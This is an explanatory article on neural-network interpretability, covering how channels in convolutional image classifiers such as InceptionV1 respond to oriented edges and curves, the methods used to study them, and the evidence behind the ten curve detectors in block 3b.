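# Channels in convolutional image classifiers that encode oriented shape parts

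## Channels, orientation and what it means to say a channel encodes a shape

A convolutional image classifier is a type of neural network that takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "sports car" or "Irish setter". It computes these scores through a series of layers. Each layer applies small sets of learned weights, called filters, at every position of its input, and each filter produces one map of responses, called a channel. Training adjusts the weights only to make the scores more accurate, so nobody chooses which patterns the filters respond to. Researchers who inspected trained classifiers nevertheless found channels that seem to respond to a recognisable piece of shape in one orientation, such as an edge at 45 degrees, an arc open to the left, a wheel under a car or a dog's head facing left. An oriented shape part is a local piece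 of shape whose direction in the image affects the channel's response.

Most of this research used three older networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. AlexNet (2012) has eight layers, and its results on ImageNet revived interest in convolutional networks. VGG-16 (2014) has thirteen convolutional layers of 3 by 3 filters followed by three fully connected layers. Vision scientists still use it as a reference model, for example in *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network*, which compares it with rats. InceptionV1 (2014), also called GoogLeNet, runs filters of several sizes side by side in its later blocks and has over 5,000 channels, according to the chapter *Learned Features*.

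### One filter, worked through

Convolutional networks differ from earlier neural networks in two ways that matter here, as Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, explain. Each unit takes its input from a small neighbourhood only, and one filter serves every position in the image. Take a filter of nine weights:

```
-1  0  1
-1  0  1
-1  0  1
```

The network lays the filter over a 3 by 3 patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel beneath it (0 for dark, 1 for bright) and adds the nine products. Here are three patches:

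```
vertical edge    horizontal edge    flat patch
   0 0 1              0 0 0            1 1 1
   0 0 1              0 0 0            1 1 1
   0 0 1              1 1 1            1 1 1
```

On the vertical edge, each row gives (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the total is 3. On the horizontal edge, the two dark rows each give 0 and the bright row gives −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, so the total is 0. Every row of the flat patch gives −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, so its total is also 0.

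The total, plus a learned constant called the bias (zero in this example), is the unit's pre-activation. Most of these networks then apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The result is the activation, and a unit "fires" when its activation is above zero. A vertical edge with the bright side on the left produces a pre-activation of −3 and an activation of 0. A flat patch produces the same activation, although its pre-activation is very different.

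Sliding the filter across a larger image produces the channel. If a 6 by 6 image is dark in its left half and bright in its right half, the channel is a 4 by 4 map in which every row is 0, 3, 3, 0, so the edge appears as a stripe of high values at its location in the image. Later layers repeat the operation on the previous layer's channels instead of brightness. A 3 by 3 filter over 64 channels has 576 weights, and it can have a positive weight on one channel at the top and on a different channel at the bottom. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a car channel built this way in block 4c of InceptionV1, with positive weights for car windows in the upper part of the filter and for wheels in the lower part.

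Turning the edge in steps of 45 degrees, and counting pixels on the boundary as dark, gives the small filter's response to orientation.

| Bright side of the edge | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| right | 3 | 3 |
| lower right | 2 | 2 |
| below | 0 | 0 |
| lower left | −2 | 0 |
| left | −3 | 0 |
| upper left | −2 | 0 |
| above | 0 | 0 |
| upper right | 2 | 2 |

A unit's tuning curve plots its activation against the angle, and the angle at the peak is the preferred orientation. The curve has a simple formula when the input is a smooth ramp of brightness instead of a sharp edge. If we number the columns x = −1, 0 and 1 from left to right and the rows y = −1, 0 and 1 from top to bottom, each weight equals its column number x. A ramp of steepness g that brightens at an angle θ from rightward has brightness g(x cos θ + y sin θ) plus a constant. In the weighted sum, the constant cancels,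 the xy terms sum to zero and x² sums to 6, so the pre-activation is 6g cos θ. The activation falls to half its peak at 60 degrees either side of the preferred direction and to zero at 90 degrees.

This tuning is broad, but a negative bias narrows it. With a bias of −2.5, the edge with its bright side on the right still gives 0.5 and the diagonals give 0. Without that bias, doubling the brightness of the bright side raises a diagonal edge's activation to 4, more than the preferred edge gave at the original contrast. An experimenter therefore cannot infer an edge's orientation from a single activation, and must hold everything except the angle constant to measure a tuning curve. The shape's symmetry also matters, since a plain bar looks the same after turning 180 degrees, while an arc, or an edge with a bright and a dark side, must turn the full 360.

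Tuning curves come from neuroscience, where physiologists record a neuron's response to bars or gratings at a series of angles. Modellers have adopted the procedure. In *Spatio-Temporally Efficient Coding Assigns Functions to Hierarchical Structures of the Visual System*, which studies a model of visual coding, not a classifier, the researchers moved bars at eight angles across each unit's input and took the largest response at each angle. The angle at the peak of the curve is the unit's preferred orientation. *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* instead measured sensitivity, or how much a whole layer's response changes for a small change in angle, and found that networks trained on ImageNet share the human pattern, with the highest sensitivity near vertical and horizontal. A single unit is least sensitive to small rotations at its preferred orientation,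 because the slope of its tuning curve is zero there.

### Tools for examining a channel

The weights of the 3 by 3 filter fully explain what it does. A channel several layers deep depends on thousands of weights over channels that themselves need explaining, so researchers study it with a few indirect methods.

The easiest way to study a channel is to run a large set of photographs through the network and sort them by how strongly the channel fires. The photographs at the top are the channel's dataset examples. These are real images, so they show what drives the channel in practice, and a researcher can sample the middle and bottom of the ranking too. However, they cannot separate the effect of a shape from that of the things that usually appear with it. *Learned Features* gives the example of a channel whose top images contain a dog and a tennis ball. The channel may respond to the dog,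 the ball or both. Similarly, a channel whose top images contain wheels may be responding to the tarmac, shadows or car bodies that usually appear with them.

Feature visualisation replaces the search with optimisation. The experimenter keeps the weights fixed, starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the channel's activation. If a_k(i, j; x) is the activation of channel k at row i and column j for the image x, and the channel has H rows and W columns, the target is the image with the highest mean activation:

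x* = arg max over x of (1/HW) Σ_{i,j} a_k(i, j; x)

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found that this plain form of the method produces images dominated by noise and fine, meaningless patterns that excite the channel but do not occur in photographs. They suspect that this is partly because pooling and strided convolution, which shrink the maps from layer to layer, leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient that guides the optimisation. The remedy is regularisation, a constraint that pushes the image towards natural structure. One form penalises rapid changes between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses real edges as well as noise. Another shifts, scales and rotates the image slightly before each step, which removes patterns that work only at one exact position. Their rotations went no further than 5 degrees, so a preferred orientation should survive them.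 A learned model of natural images gives the most realistic pictures, but nobody can be sure which details came from the channel and which from the model.

Feature visualisation gives better evidence about causes than dataset examples do, because the optimiser adds patterns that raise the activation, whereas a pattern in a dataset example may only appear alongside whatever raises it. However, feature visualisation usually produces one extreme image. The channel may behave differently on ordinary photographs, and a single image can mislead about what the channel responds to. For unit 143 of block 4a, the first result in *Feature Visualization* looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers generated several different images, some had no eyes, and fur texture became the better description. The dataset examples supported this description, and included a spoon with roughly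 the colour and texture of dog fur.

Attribution divides an activation or class score for one image among the pixels or earlier units that produced it. Within a single layer the division is exact, because the pre-activation is a sum in which each input contributes its value times its weight. In the vertical-edge patch, the three bright pixels contribute 1 each. Across many layers, the ReLUs break this additivity, and different methods divide the same score differently. Attribution can locate the part of a photograph that made a channel fire, which helps in the dog and tennis ball example. However, it explains only one image at a time and handles absent features poorly. The left column of the vertical-edge patch is dark, so each of its pixels contributes −1 × 0 = 0, but brightening that column lowers the total from 3 to 0.

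In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) study this problem in full-sized networks. They say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept when adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation, and they argue that an "Irish setter" score can depend partly on the absence of other breeds' snouts. Ordinary attribution on pictures of setters cannot reveal this, because those snouts are not in the pictures. They propose computing the attribution for the setter class on images of other classes, where the snouts are present and can receive negative values. In the same way, the toy filter's left column shows its contribution of −3 on the flat bright patch. For feature visualisation, they propose minimising the pre-activation instead of maximising it. *Learned Features* shows both kinds of image for unit 484 of block 4d in InceptionV1. The maximising image contains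 wheels, and the minimising image contains something that seems to have eyes, which the channel's top photographs would not have revealed.

Synthetic stimuli are images that the experimenter draws, varying one property at a time. *Improving Machine Vision Using Human Perceptual Representations* measured how units in VGG-16 respond to Gabor images, which are soft-edged patches of stripes, at 8 orientations and 6 stripe widths. The researchers averaged over orientation to study stripe width, but averaging the same responses over stripe width would give an orientation tuning curve. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, 2018) examined single units as an electrophysiologist would and compared their preferences for boundary shapes with those of neurons in V4, a mid-level area of the primate visual system. Drawn stimuli give the cleanest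 evidence about orientation because nothing else changes with the angle. However, the experimenter only learns about the shapes they thought to draw, and a unit that responds well to a line drawing can respond to something else in photographs.

While all of these tools examine what goes into a channel, ablation measures how the network's predictions change when the channel is removed, usually by setting its activation to zero everywhere. A drop in a class score shows that the network was relying on the channel for that image, but not what the channel responds to. The absence of a drop is also hard to interpret, because other channels may carry the same information. *Learned Features* reports that Network Dissection, a method that matches channels with labelled image regions, found 95 channels for dogs in a VGG network, 91 of them in one layer. Removing one of the 91 might change very little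 even if the network relies heavily on the group. Setting a channel to zero can also put later layers in a state that no photograph produces, so some of the drop may be an artefact of the removal.

### The claims inside "this channel encodes a wheel"

A sentence like "this channel encodes a wheel" can mean at least five things:

1. The channel fires on wheels.
2. The wheel causes the firing, and not the road or the car body that accompanies it.
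3. The channel fires on wheels of many kinds: spoked and solid, large and small, on cars and on carts.
4. The channel fires on nothing else.
5. Later layers use the channel to recognise wheels, or things with wheels.

The first four claims follow distinctions that Nick Cammarata and colleagues drew in 2020 in work on curve detectors in InceptionV1. They considered it fairly easy to show that strong firing goes with the expected shape, and treated causality, generality and purity (claims 2, 3 and 4) as contentious. For an oriented part, each claim has to include the orientation. A channel for dog heads facing left should fire on left-facing heads of many breeds, but not on their mirror images.

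Even the plain claim about firing is ambiguous. It could refer to how often a wheel is present when the channel is active, or how often the channel is active when a wheel is present. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate the difference in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with an imagined unit that fires on pets. Of six pictures, it fires on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The first test measures the share of active pictures that fit the description, so "animal" scores a perfect 1, the same as "pet", even though it is too broad. The second measures the share of pictures fitting the description that activate the unit, so "dog" also scores 1, even though it is too narrow. The paper calls the first measure recall and the second precision, which is the reverse of the usual naming if the unit is treated as a detector. Dividing the number of pictures that both activate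 the unit and fit the description by the number that do either gives 1 for "pet" and at most 0.67 for the others.

Showing people a channel's top images and asking whether they contain wheels tests only the inputs that activate the channel highly. The answers can't show whether the channel responds to wheels, to round objects or to parts of vehicles. Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 scoring measures by corrupting the labels so that a correct description became too narrow or too broad, then seeing whether the score fell as it should. Five measures passed, but scoring only the highly activating inputs failed. Much of the older evidence about channels comes from this kind of test, so it supports less than it seems to.

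Showing that a shape causes a channel to activate requires intervening on the image, using feature visualisation, a drawn stimulus, or a photograph with a part such as a wheel edited out. Attribution helps to choose between candidate causes within a photograph. Testing whether the response generalises requires varied images. Dataset examples already provide this variety, and drawn stimuli make it possible to control it.

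Purity is the hardest of the four to establish, because it is a claim about every image that the experimenter did not try. Even for their best cases, Olah and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not exclude a second kind of stimulus, and only suggest that any such stimulus is rare or has a weaker effect. Many channels are clearly not pure. Some units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues' standard example is unit 55 of block 4e in InceptionV1, which fires on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Feature Visualization* had described the same unit three years earlier as responding to cats, foxes and cars, so even the list of things it responds to depends on who examines it and how. A unit that fires on dog heads facing either way is not polysemantic, because its stimuli look different but are all dog heads. Polysemantic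 units make a network's computation harder to trace, because a single weight between two units with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

The last claim, about use, needs separate evidence because a channel could satisfy the other four perfectly and have almost no effect on any prediction. Oikarinen and colleagues limit their framework to descriptions of which inputs activate a unit, leaving out descriptions of its effect on the output. Olah and colleagues treat "feature use" as a separate argument, based on the weights that lead out of a channel. Curve detectors, for instance, feed into units for circles and spirals. Such weights show that the next layer receives the signal in a sensible arrangement, but not how much a class score depends on it. Olah and colleagues also propose a more demanding standard, that someone who understands a circuit (a set of units and the weights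 between them) should be able to predict what will change when the weights are edited.

Ablation, or removing a channel, is the most direct test of whether the classifier uses it, but the effect has to match what the channel is said to encode. If a channel encodes wheels and the classifier relies on it, removing it should lower the scores of cars and carts in photographs where the wheels are visible, and leave most other scores alone. A general loss of accuracy would show that the channel matters, but not that the classifier uses it to detect wheels. The classifier also may not need a wheel channel at all. *Learned Features* describes a Network Dissection experiment that replaced the 256 channels of one layer with 256 mixtures of them, chosen so that the network classified as well as before. Fewer of the mixtures than of the original channels matched a human concept.

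## Ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 and what they respond to

The curve detectors of InceptionV1 are probably the most closely studied units in any image classifier. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months studying them for *Curve Detectors*. Most researchers accept that the first layer of a classifier contains edge filters, but many doubt that deeper units respond to anything a person could name. The team chose curves because of this disagreement. A curve detector is only a modest step beyond an edge filter, curves are easy to draw, and the units are close enough to the pixels that an experimenter can trace every connection back to the image.

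The ten curve detectors are among the 480 units in block 3b. Each responds most strongly to an arc in its own orientation with a radius of about 60 pixels, and gets its input mainly from smaller curve detectors and line detectors in block 3a. Olah and colleagues found similar units in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, though they call this evidence anecdotal. Some of their experiments needed a lot of manual work, so they ran those on a single unit, 3b:379.

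Cammarata and colleagues claim that curves cause each unit to fire, that each responds to many kinds of curve and to little else, and that the ten units together cover every orientation.

### Feature visualisation and ordinary photographs

Optimising an image to activate any one of the units produced a curve. The two sides of the curve had bright, opposite hues, and short lines ran perpendicular to its boundary.

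A single optimised image could hide a second stimulus that works almost as well, so the authors repeated the procedure with a diversity term. The optimiser then produces several images at once and loses points when they resemble each other. In the version that *Feature Visualization* describes, the experimenter first computes a table G_p for each image p, with one entry for every pair of channels i and j in a layer:

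G_p(i, j) = Σ_{x,y} a_i(x, y) · a_j(x, y)

An entry is large when both channels fire strongly at the same positions. The diversity term compares the tables of every pair of images:

C = − Σ_p Σ_{q≠p} cos(G_p, G_q)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for proportional tables and 0 for tables with no overlap. The optimiser maximises C together with the activation, so near-duplicate images lower the score, and a different kind of image raises it if that image still activates the unit.

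Even with this incentive, every image showed a curve. This is good evidence that the unit does not respond about equally to curves and to something unrelated. It is weaker evidence against a minor second stimulus, because an image that activates the unit only slightly would reduce total activation by more than it added in diversity. The diversity term also does not specifically reward new shapes. The tables sum over positions and discard where the channels fired, so curves in several textures can satisfy the term.

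"Curve Detectors" reports the pre-activations of 3b:379 across ImageNet, not just its strongest activations. The mean pre-activation was about −200, and the unit fired in 11% of cases. Among these, the frequency falls exponentially as the activation rises. If τ is the mean activation of the firing cases, the proportion of all cases with an activation above t is 0.11 · e^(−t/τ), so about 0.5% of cases have an activation above 3τ.

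Among images sampled at random from each part of this range, those with the highest activations contained curves like the one in the feature visualisation. Images with weak positive activations contained imperfect curves, such as ones that were too flat or slightly off the preferred orientation. Images with pre-activations near zero mostly contained straight lines or no arcs, although some had curves about 45 degrees off. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees off. A curve in the wrong orientation therefore suppresses the unit more than the absence of a curve does, but this difference shows only in the pre-activations.

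### Eight hundred images labelled by hand

Nick Cammarata then labelled over 800 images without seeing how strongly each one activated 3b:379. The team had drawn a fixed number at random from each level of activation, in bins of 100. He used four labels:

- **Curve:** a curve in roughly the orientation of the feature visualisation, crossing most of the width of the image.
- **Imperfect curve:** a similar curve with at least one significant defect, such as flatness, an angle that interrupts the arc or a slightly different orientation.
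- **Unrelated:** no curve.
- **Opposing curve:** a curve more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

The labels separated cleanly by activation, with curves at the top, but many images that Cammarata had labelled as neither curves nor imperfect curves also activated the unit. Some of these labels may have been mistakes. After looking at hundreds of curves, he began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was in the picture or an illusion. He was also the only labeller, and as an author he knew what the unit was supposed to detect. Hiding the activations stopped him from fitting his labels to them, but a second labeller might have separated "imperfect curve" from "unrelated" differently.

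A bigger problem with the sampling is that taking equal numbers from each bin makes strong activations look common, when they are extremely rare in ImageNet. Once the labelled sample was rescaled to the real frequencies, strong activations became too rare to see on the plot, and most of the images labelled as curves seemed to fall where the unit fired weakly or not at all. The paper attributes this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. It omits precision and recall because recall would depend mostly on the cases where the unit did not fire strongly, and so on the labelling errors there.

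Instead they weighted each activation by its contribution to the expected value. The expected value is the average activation over all cases:

E[a] = Σ a · p(a)

where p(a) is the proportion of cases with activation a. Each level of activation contributes a · p(a), so silent cases contribute nothing, and one case at 900 contributes as much as nine at 100. The following table applies this to an invented unit and 1,000 image patches. The "curves" column counts both curves and imperfect curves.

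| Activation | Patches | Curves | Total activation | Activation from curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 890 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 300 | 25 | 15 | 7,500 | 4,500 |
| 900 | 5 | 5 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 20,000 | 11,000 |

The invented unit fires on 110 patches, and only 40 of them (36%) are curves. It is silent or fires at its weakest level on two thirds of the curves. But curves account for 11,000 of the 20,000 units of activation, or 55%. Weighting by activation also removes the effect of labelling errors among silent patches. If the labeller wrongly labelled another 2% of the silent patches as curves, the proportion of curves that activate the unit would drop from 67% to 51%, but the share of activation from curves would stay at 55%.

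For 3b:379, the real figure was also 55%, which the authors regard as a conservative estimate. This answers the objection that strong activations are too rare to matter. With an exponential tail, activations above 3τ make up e^(−3), or 5%, of the cases where a unit fires, but they contribute (1 + 3) · e^(−3), or 20%, of the expected value.

The other 45% comes from images that Cammarata labelled as unrelated or as opposing curves. "Curve Detectors" attributes this to labelling errors and noisy images that make the unit misfire. The 55% figure does not rule out a weak second function, which would produce the same number. It also does not measure the unit's influence on the classifier's predictions. The paper offers average activation as a reasonable estimate of how much each activation level matters to the rest of the network, but notes that max pooling, which passes on only the highest value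 in a neighbourhood, would give strong activations more importance than this estimate does.

### Attribution to the previous layer

Many of the photographs that most strongly activate 3b:379 show clocks. To find out whether the unit was responding to the curved rim or to something else about clocks, researchers divided its pre-activation among the units of the previous layer.

With h_i for the activations of that layer, w_i for the weights and b for the bias, the pre-activation is

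z = b + Σ w_i · h_i

and the attribution to input i is its activation times its weight, w_i · h_i. For a 5 by 5 filter over the 256 channels of 3a, there are 6,400 such products, one for each channel at each position. Here is the calculation for a photograph of a clock, with three invented input units and a bias of −4.

| Input unit responds to | Activation | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
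| small arc, same orientation | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| printed numerals | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| small arc, opposite orientation | 1 | −2 | −2 |

The pre-activation is 12 + 1 − 2 − 4 = 7. The numerals unit is the most active of the three, but it adds only 1, so this invented detector fires because of the arc. These contributions are exact because the inputs do not interact. Setting the arc unit to zero lowers the pre-activation from 7 to −5, and the drop would be 12 whatever the other two units' activations were. After the ReLU, the activation drops only from 7 to 0.

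Cammarata and colleagues describe the pre-activation of a curve detector in 3b as a linear function of 3a, which is a slight simplification. Block 3b splits into parallel branches, and *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that all 30 of its curve-related units are in the branch with 5 by 5 filters, which has only 96 of the block's 480 units. This branch starts with a 1 by 1 convolution that reduces the channels of 3a to a much smaller set, and a ReLU sits between the two convolutions (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020, *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*). The pre-activation is exactly linear in the reduced channels after the ReLU, but not in 3a. To express it in terms of 3a, the researchers multiply the two sets of weights together and ignore the ReLU.

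This shortcut can give wrong results. Suppose the numerals unit in the example reaches the detector only through a squeezed channel that other inputs have pushed below zero. The ReLU blocks that channel, so the numerals contribute nothing, but the multiplied weights still count their contribution as 1. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) shows a more serious failure for boundary detectors in 3b. Units two layers earlier both excite and inhibit these detectors, depending on the image, and the two effects cancel in the multiplied weights, so a strong influence looks like none. One remedy the paper suggests is to compute the gradient for the particular image, which accounts for which ReLUs are active. There is no sign that the shortcut seriously distorts the results for curve detectors, but it makes the attribution to 3a an approximation.

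Thousands of attributions are hard to read, so "Curve Detectors" turns them into pictures by running feature visualisation on the whole combination of 3a units, with each unit weighted by the absolute value of its attribution. For photographs that activated 3b:379, the pictures showed curves, and the paper concludes that the unit was responding to the curves and not to objects that happen to contain them. The pictures also revealed faint curves in many of the images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. The paper suggests that 3b:379 detects curves better than a person does on these images.

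That conclusion needs some caution. Taking the absolute value makes inhibiting arcs as prominent as exciting ones, so a visible curve did not necessarily make the unit fire. The pictures are also composed of the stimuli for units in 3a, and the 3a units with large weights to 3b:379 are mostly curve and line detectors. A faint curve in such a picture therefore shows that earlier curve detectors fired there, but not necessarily that a careful observer would accept that the photograph contains a curve. New labellers re-examining the images could have helped to settle that.

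### Rotated photographs

All the tests so far concern one unit at one orientation. "Curve Detectors" compares the ten by rotating photographs that activated a curve detector and recording every unit's response. The paper calls the result a joint tuning curve. Each unit's activation formed a roughly Gaussian bump around its preferred orientation, and as one unit stopped firing, the next one started.

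This is good evidence that the units detect rotated versions of the same thing, since the same photograph activates one after another as it rotates. It is also evidence that colour and texture are not the main reason the units fire, because rotation leaves colours unchanged and many textures nearly so, and a unit that depended on them would keep firing. However, rotating a photograph does not change the curve's radius, contrast or background, and an experimenter cannot easily vary these one at a time in a photograph.

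### Drawn curves

Curves drawn for the experiment varied in orientation and radius, and a heat map showed the activation for each combination. The most effective of these simple drawings had an orientation and curvature similar to those in the feature visualisation, and drove the units up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on ImageNet.

The unit's activations include many zeros and have an exponential tail, so high values are less exceptional than on a bell curve, where a value 24 standard deviations above the mean would essentially never occur. If the standard deviation was measured after the ReLU and the unit fires in 11% of cases, the mean is 0.11τ and the standard deviation is √(0.22 − 0.11²) · τ, or about 0.46τ. A response 24 standard deviations above the mean is then about 11τ. If the tail stays exponential that far, responses at least this strong occur in roughly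 two cases in a million (0.11 · e^(−11)). The drawings are therefore far outside what the unit normally receives, but natural images might occasionally produce equally strong responses.

The high activations on the heat map form a triangle because tightly curved arcs activate a unit over a wide range of orientations, and the range narrows as the arcs become flatter. "Curve Detectors" explains this by comparing a full circle, which contains curves in every orientation, with a straight line, which contains none. A tight arc is closer to a circle and includes more orientations, so some part of it is more likely to match the unit.

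The triangle has wispy streaks, where a barely perceptible change in orientation or radius moves the activation by several standard deviations. "Curve Detectors" calls the units "fragile and non-robust" and reports the same problem in other families of units, as early as the edge detectors of the second layer. The experiment varied only orientation and radius, and the paper suggests that changing the pixels freely would probably reveal worse weaknesses. Overall, a unit fires gradually less as a curve turns away from its preferred orientation, but the streaks mean this does not hold for every small step.

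Further tests varied the colours of the drawings and compared filled shapes with outlines. They confirmed what the photographs had suggested, that the units respond to curves largely regardless of colour, lighting or fill. The feature visualisations show bright, contrasting hues, which Olah and colleagues describe as a preference for different colours on the two sides of a curve. A unit with this preference can still respond to many pairs of colours, so the hues do not contradict the test results.

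Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later repeated the drawn-curve test on the same units. Gorton warns anyone repeating the test that a popular PyTorch version of InceptionV1 had small errors in one normalisation step that made it behave significantly differently from the original.

### Edges and angles

The curve detectors also respond somewhat to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations. This could be a natural extension of curve detection, since a straight edge is the limit of a curve as its radius approaches infinity. Or the units may respond to any shape with a suitable orientation, of which curves are only one example.

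A test of this replaced the curves with angles, made of two straight lines that meet at a corner, and varied them in the same way. If only the general orientation mattered, angles and curves should give similar maps. Instead, the triangle broke up into two lines of activation. Each line marks the drawings in which one arm of the angle lies along the tangent of the unit's preferred curve. The lines meet where the angle as a whole looks most like that curve, and activation is highest there. A weaker copy of the pattern appears on one side of the map. The proposed explanation is the same, except that the inhibiting side of the angle faces outwards.

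They then rounded the corner in steps until the angle became an arc. The strongest activation rose at every step, and the space between the two lines filled in to form the triangle. This is perhaps the most informative of the experiments with drawings, since it compares curves directly with their closest alternatives. It shows that each arm of an angle activates the unit a little because it resembles part of a curve, and that a smooth arc activates it most. They acknowledge that they could not draw every possible shape, but angles and edges are the most obvious alternatives.

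### Combing

The units respond more strongly to curves that have short perpendicular lines both inside and outside the arc, like the teeth of a comb. This effect, called "combing", remains unexplained. It is clearest in the feature visualisations, and it appears in curve detectors from many models, including ones trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. It also spoiled the output of a prototype that used the attributions to trace curves in photographs, because it added unwanted lines along the edges.

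The authors discuss several explanations and favour none of them:

- Many curved objects have such lines. Wheels have spokes, and clocks have markings around the rim.
- Combing may let later layers use curve detectors to recognise fur.
- Perpendicular lines may increase the contrast between the curve and its surroundings. Curves in the wrong orientation suppress a unit the most, so a unit that responds to a change of direction at the boundary might respond better to perpendicular lines than to a plain background.
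- Combing may be a by-product of the way the network builds the units. A curve detector has to distinguish a single strong line from a repeating texture, and seems to do so partly through weak inhibition from parallel lines beside the curve. A positive response to perpendicular lines may be a convenient way to achieve a similar effect without extra units in the layer before.

Line detectors also show combing, as does almost any shape unit that depends on lines. This makes wheels and clocks less convincing as the whole explanation, although they could still contribute. Cammarata and colleagues also see weak evidence of combing in the brain. When researchers used a method similar to feature visualisation on a neuron in area V4 of a macaque, one of the most effective images was a circular shape with lines sticking outwards.

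The units show combing, meaning they respond more strongly to a curve when lines cross it at right angles. A spoked wheel should activate them more than a bare hoop of the same size, so it is incomplete to say that they respond purely to curves, even if nothing unrelated to curves activates them.

### Gaps between the preferred orientations

The ten curve detectors don't cover all orientations evenly. On a radial tuning curve, the direction from the centre represents the orientation of the stimulus and the distance from the centre represents the activation. Ten evenly spaced units would be 36 degrees apart, but plotting all ten together shows two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, so some orientations activate none of the detectors strongly.

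The same kind of plot shows that the 3b units are cleaner than earlier ones. Curve detectors in conv2d2 and 3a have a second, weaker response, called an echo, to curves turned by 180 degrees. The 3b units have no echoes. The description starts to change again in the next block, where unit 4a:406 looks like a detector for upward-facing curves but responds to the tops of cups and pans.

Cammarata and colleagues partly explain the gaps by pointing to double curve detectors in 3b, which respond to curves in two different orientations and help to cover the missing ones. With these included, the block as a whole can still be said to respond to every orientation. However, a double curve detector can give the same activation for either of its two curves, so later layers need information from other units to distinguish between them. Gorton later found combinations of units that respond to single curves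 in several of the gaps, and Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that all the curve detectors read from one continuous representation of curves.

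## How edge channels are combined into curve detectors

In most of the experiments on the ten curve detectors, researchers changed the image and recorded the response. They can also study the weights. The detectors are in block 3b, the fifth layer of InceptionV1, so researchers can trace a detector's inputs back to the pixels through four earlier layers and check whether the weights would make it respond to curves.

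These five layers contain 1,056 units. Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI sorted them into families, groups of units that respond to the same thing in different orientations, sizes or colours. In the first layer, 85% of the filters detect lines or contrasting colours, according to *Distill*, a summary of the taxonomy in the newsletter Dynamically Typed. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports fifteen units in layer 3a that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other.

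| Layer | Filter size | Units | Some of the families |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7 by 7 | 64 | edge and colour-contrast filters (85%, about 54 units) |
| conv2d1 | 1 by 1 | 64 | edge units that tolerate shifts and reversed contrast |
| conv2d2 | 3 by 3 | 192 | line detectors (about 25%, or 48 units), tiny curves, corners, one tiny circle detector |
| 3a | several | 256 | small curves, small circles, 15 high-low frequency detectors |
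| 3b | several | 480 | 10 curve detectors, double curves, circles, spirals, object boundaries |

The counts depend on human judgement. Olah's team studied some units for months and many others for a few minutes, and they acknowledge that the families may be partly arbitrary. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) used a more automatic method, dimensionality reduction, to find the main ways responses vary. The method recovered the known dimensions of an artificial bank of edge filters and produced candidate dimensions for InceptionV1's first two layers.

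### Edge filters in conv2d0

The edge filters in the first layer resemble Gabor functions. A Gabor function is a patch of stripes that fades out from its centre:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′/λ + φ)

where x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ. The exponential is the fading patch and the cosine is the stripes. Five parameters control the shape:

- **θ, the orientation,** is the direction across the stripes. With θ = 0 the stripes are vertical, and the filter responds to vertical edges.
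- **λ, the wavelength,** is the combined width of one light and one dark stripe.
- **φ, the phase,** sets where the stripes fall. With φ = 0 a light stripe runs through the centre, which suits a thin line. With φ = −90° one side of the centre is dark and the other is light, which suits an edge.
- **σ, the width,** sets how far the stripes extend before they fade.
- **γ, the aspect ratio,** stretches the patch. Values below 1 make it longer along the stripes than across them.

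With θ = 0, λ = 4 pixels, φ = −90° and a very large σ, the function gives the 3 by 3 filter from the first section, with columns of −1, 0 and 1.

The real filters in conv2d0 are messier than the formula. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) show the first layer of a later version of InceptionV1 instead, because its filters are cleaner. They think the improvement comes from the later version's use of batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training and probably gave the early layers a better training signal.

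### Shifts and reversed contrast in conv2d1

A single Gabor filter is sensitive to the exact position of an edge. If a striped image has the same wavelength and orientation as the filter, the filter's response is roughly proportional to cos(ψ − φ), where ψ is the phase of the stripes. Moving the image by a quarter of a wavelength can take the response from its maximum to zero. Swapping light and dark turns a positive response negative, and the ReLU then sets it to zero.

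Nearly every Gabor filter in conv2d0 has a partner whose weights are its negative. If a filter's pre-activation is p, its partner's is −p, and a unit in conv2d1 that adds the two activations receives

max(0, p) + max(0, −p) = |p|

which is the same for either contrast. Adding a second pair of filters, with phases a quarter of a cycle away from the first, also makes the unit tolerate shifts. The sum is then |cos ψ| + |sin ψ|, which stays between 1 and 1.41 wherever the stripes fall, while one filter alone varies between 0 and 1.

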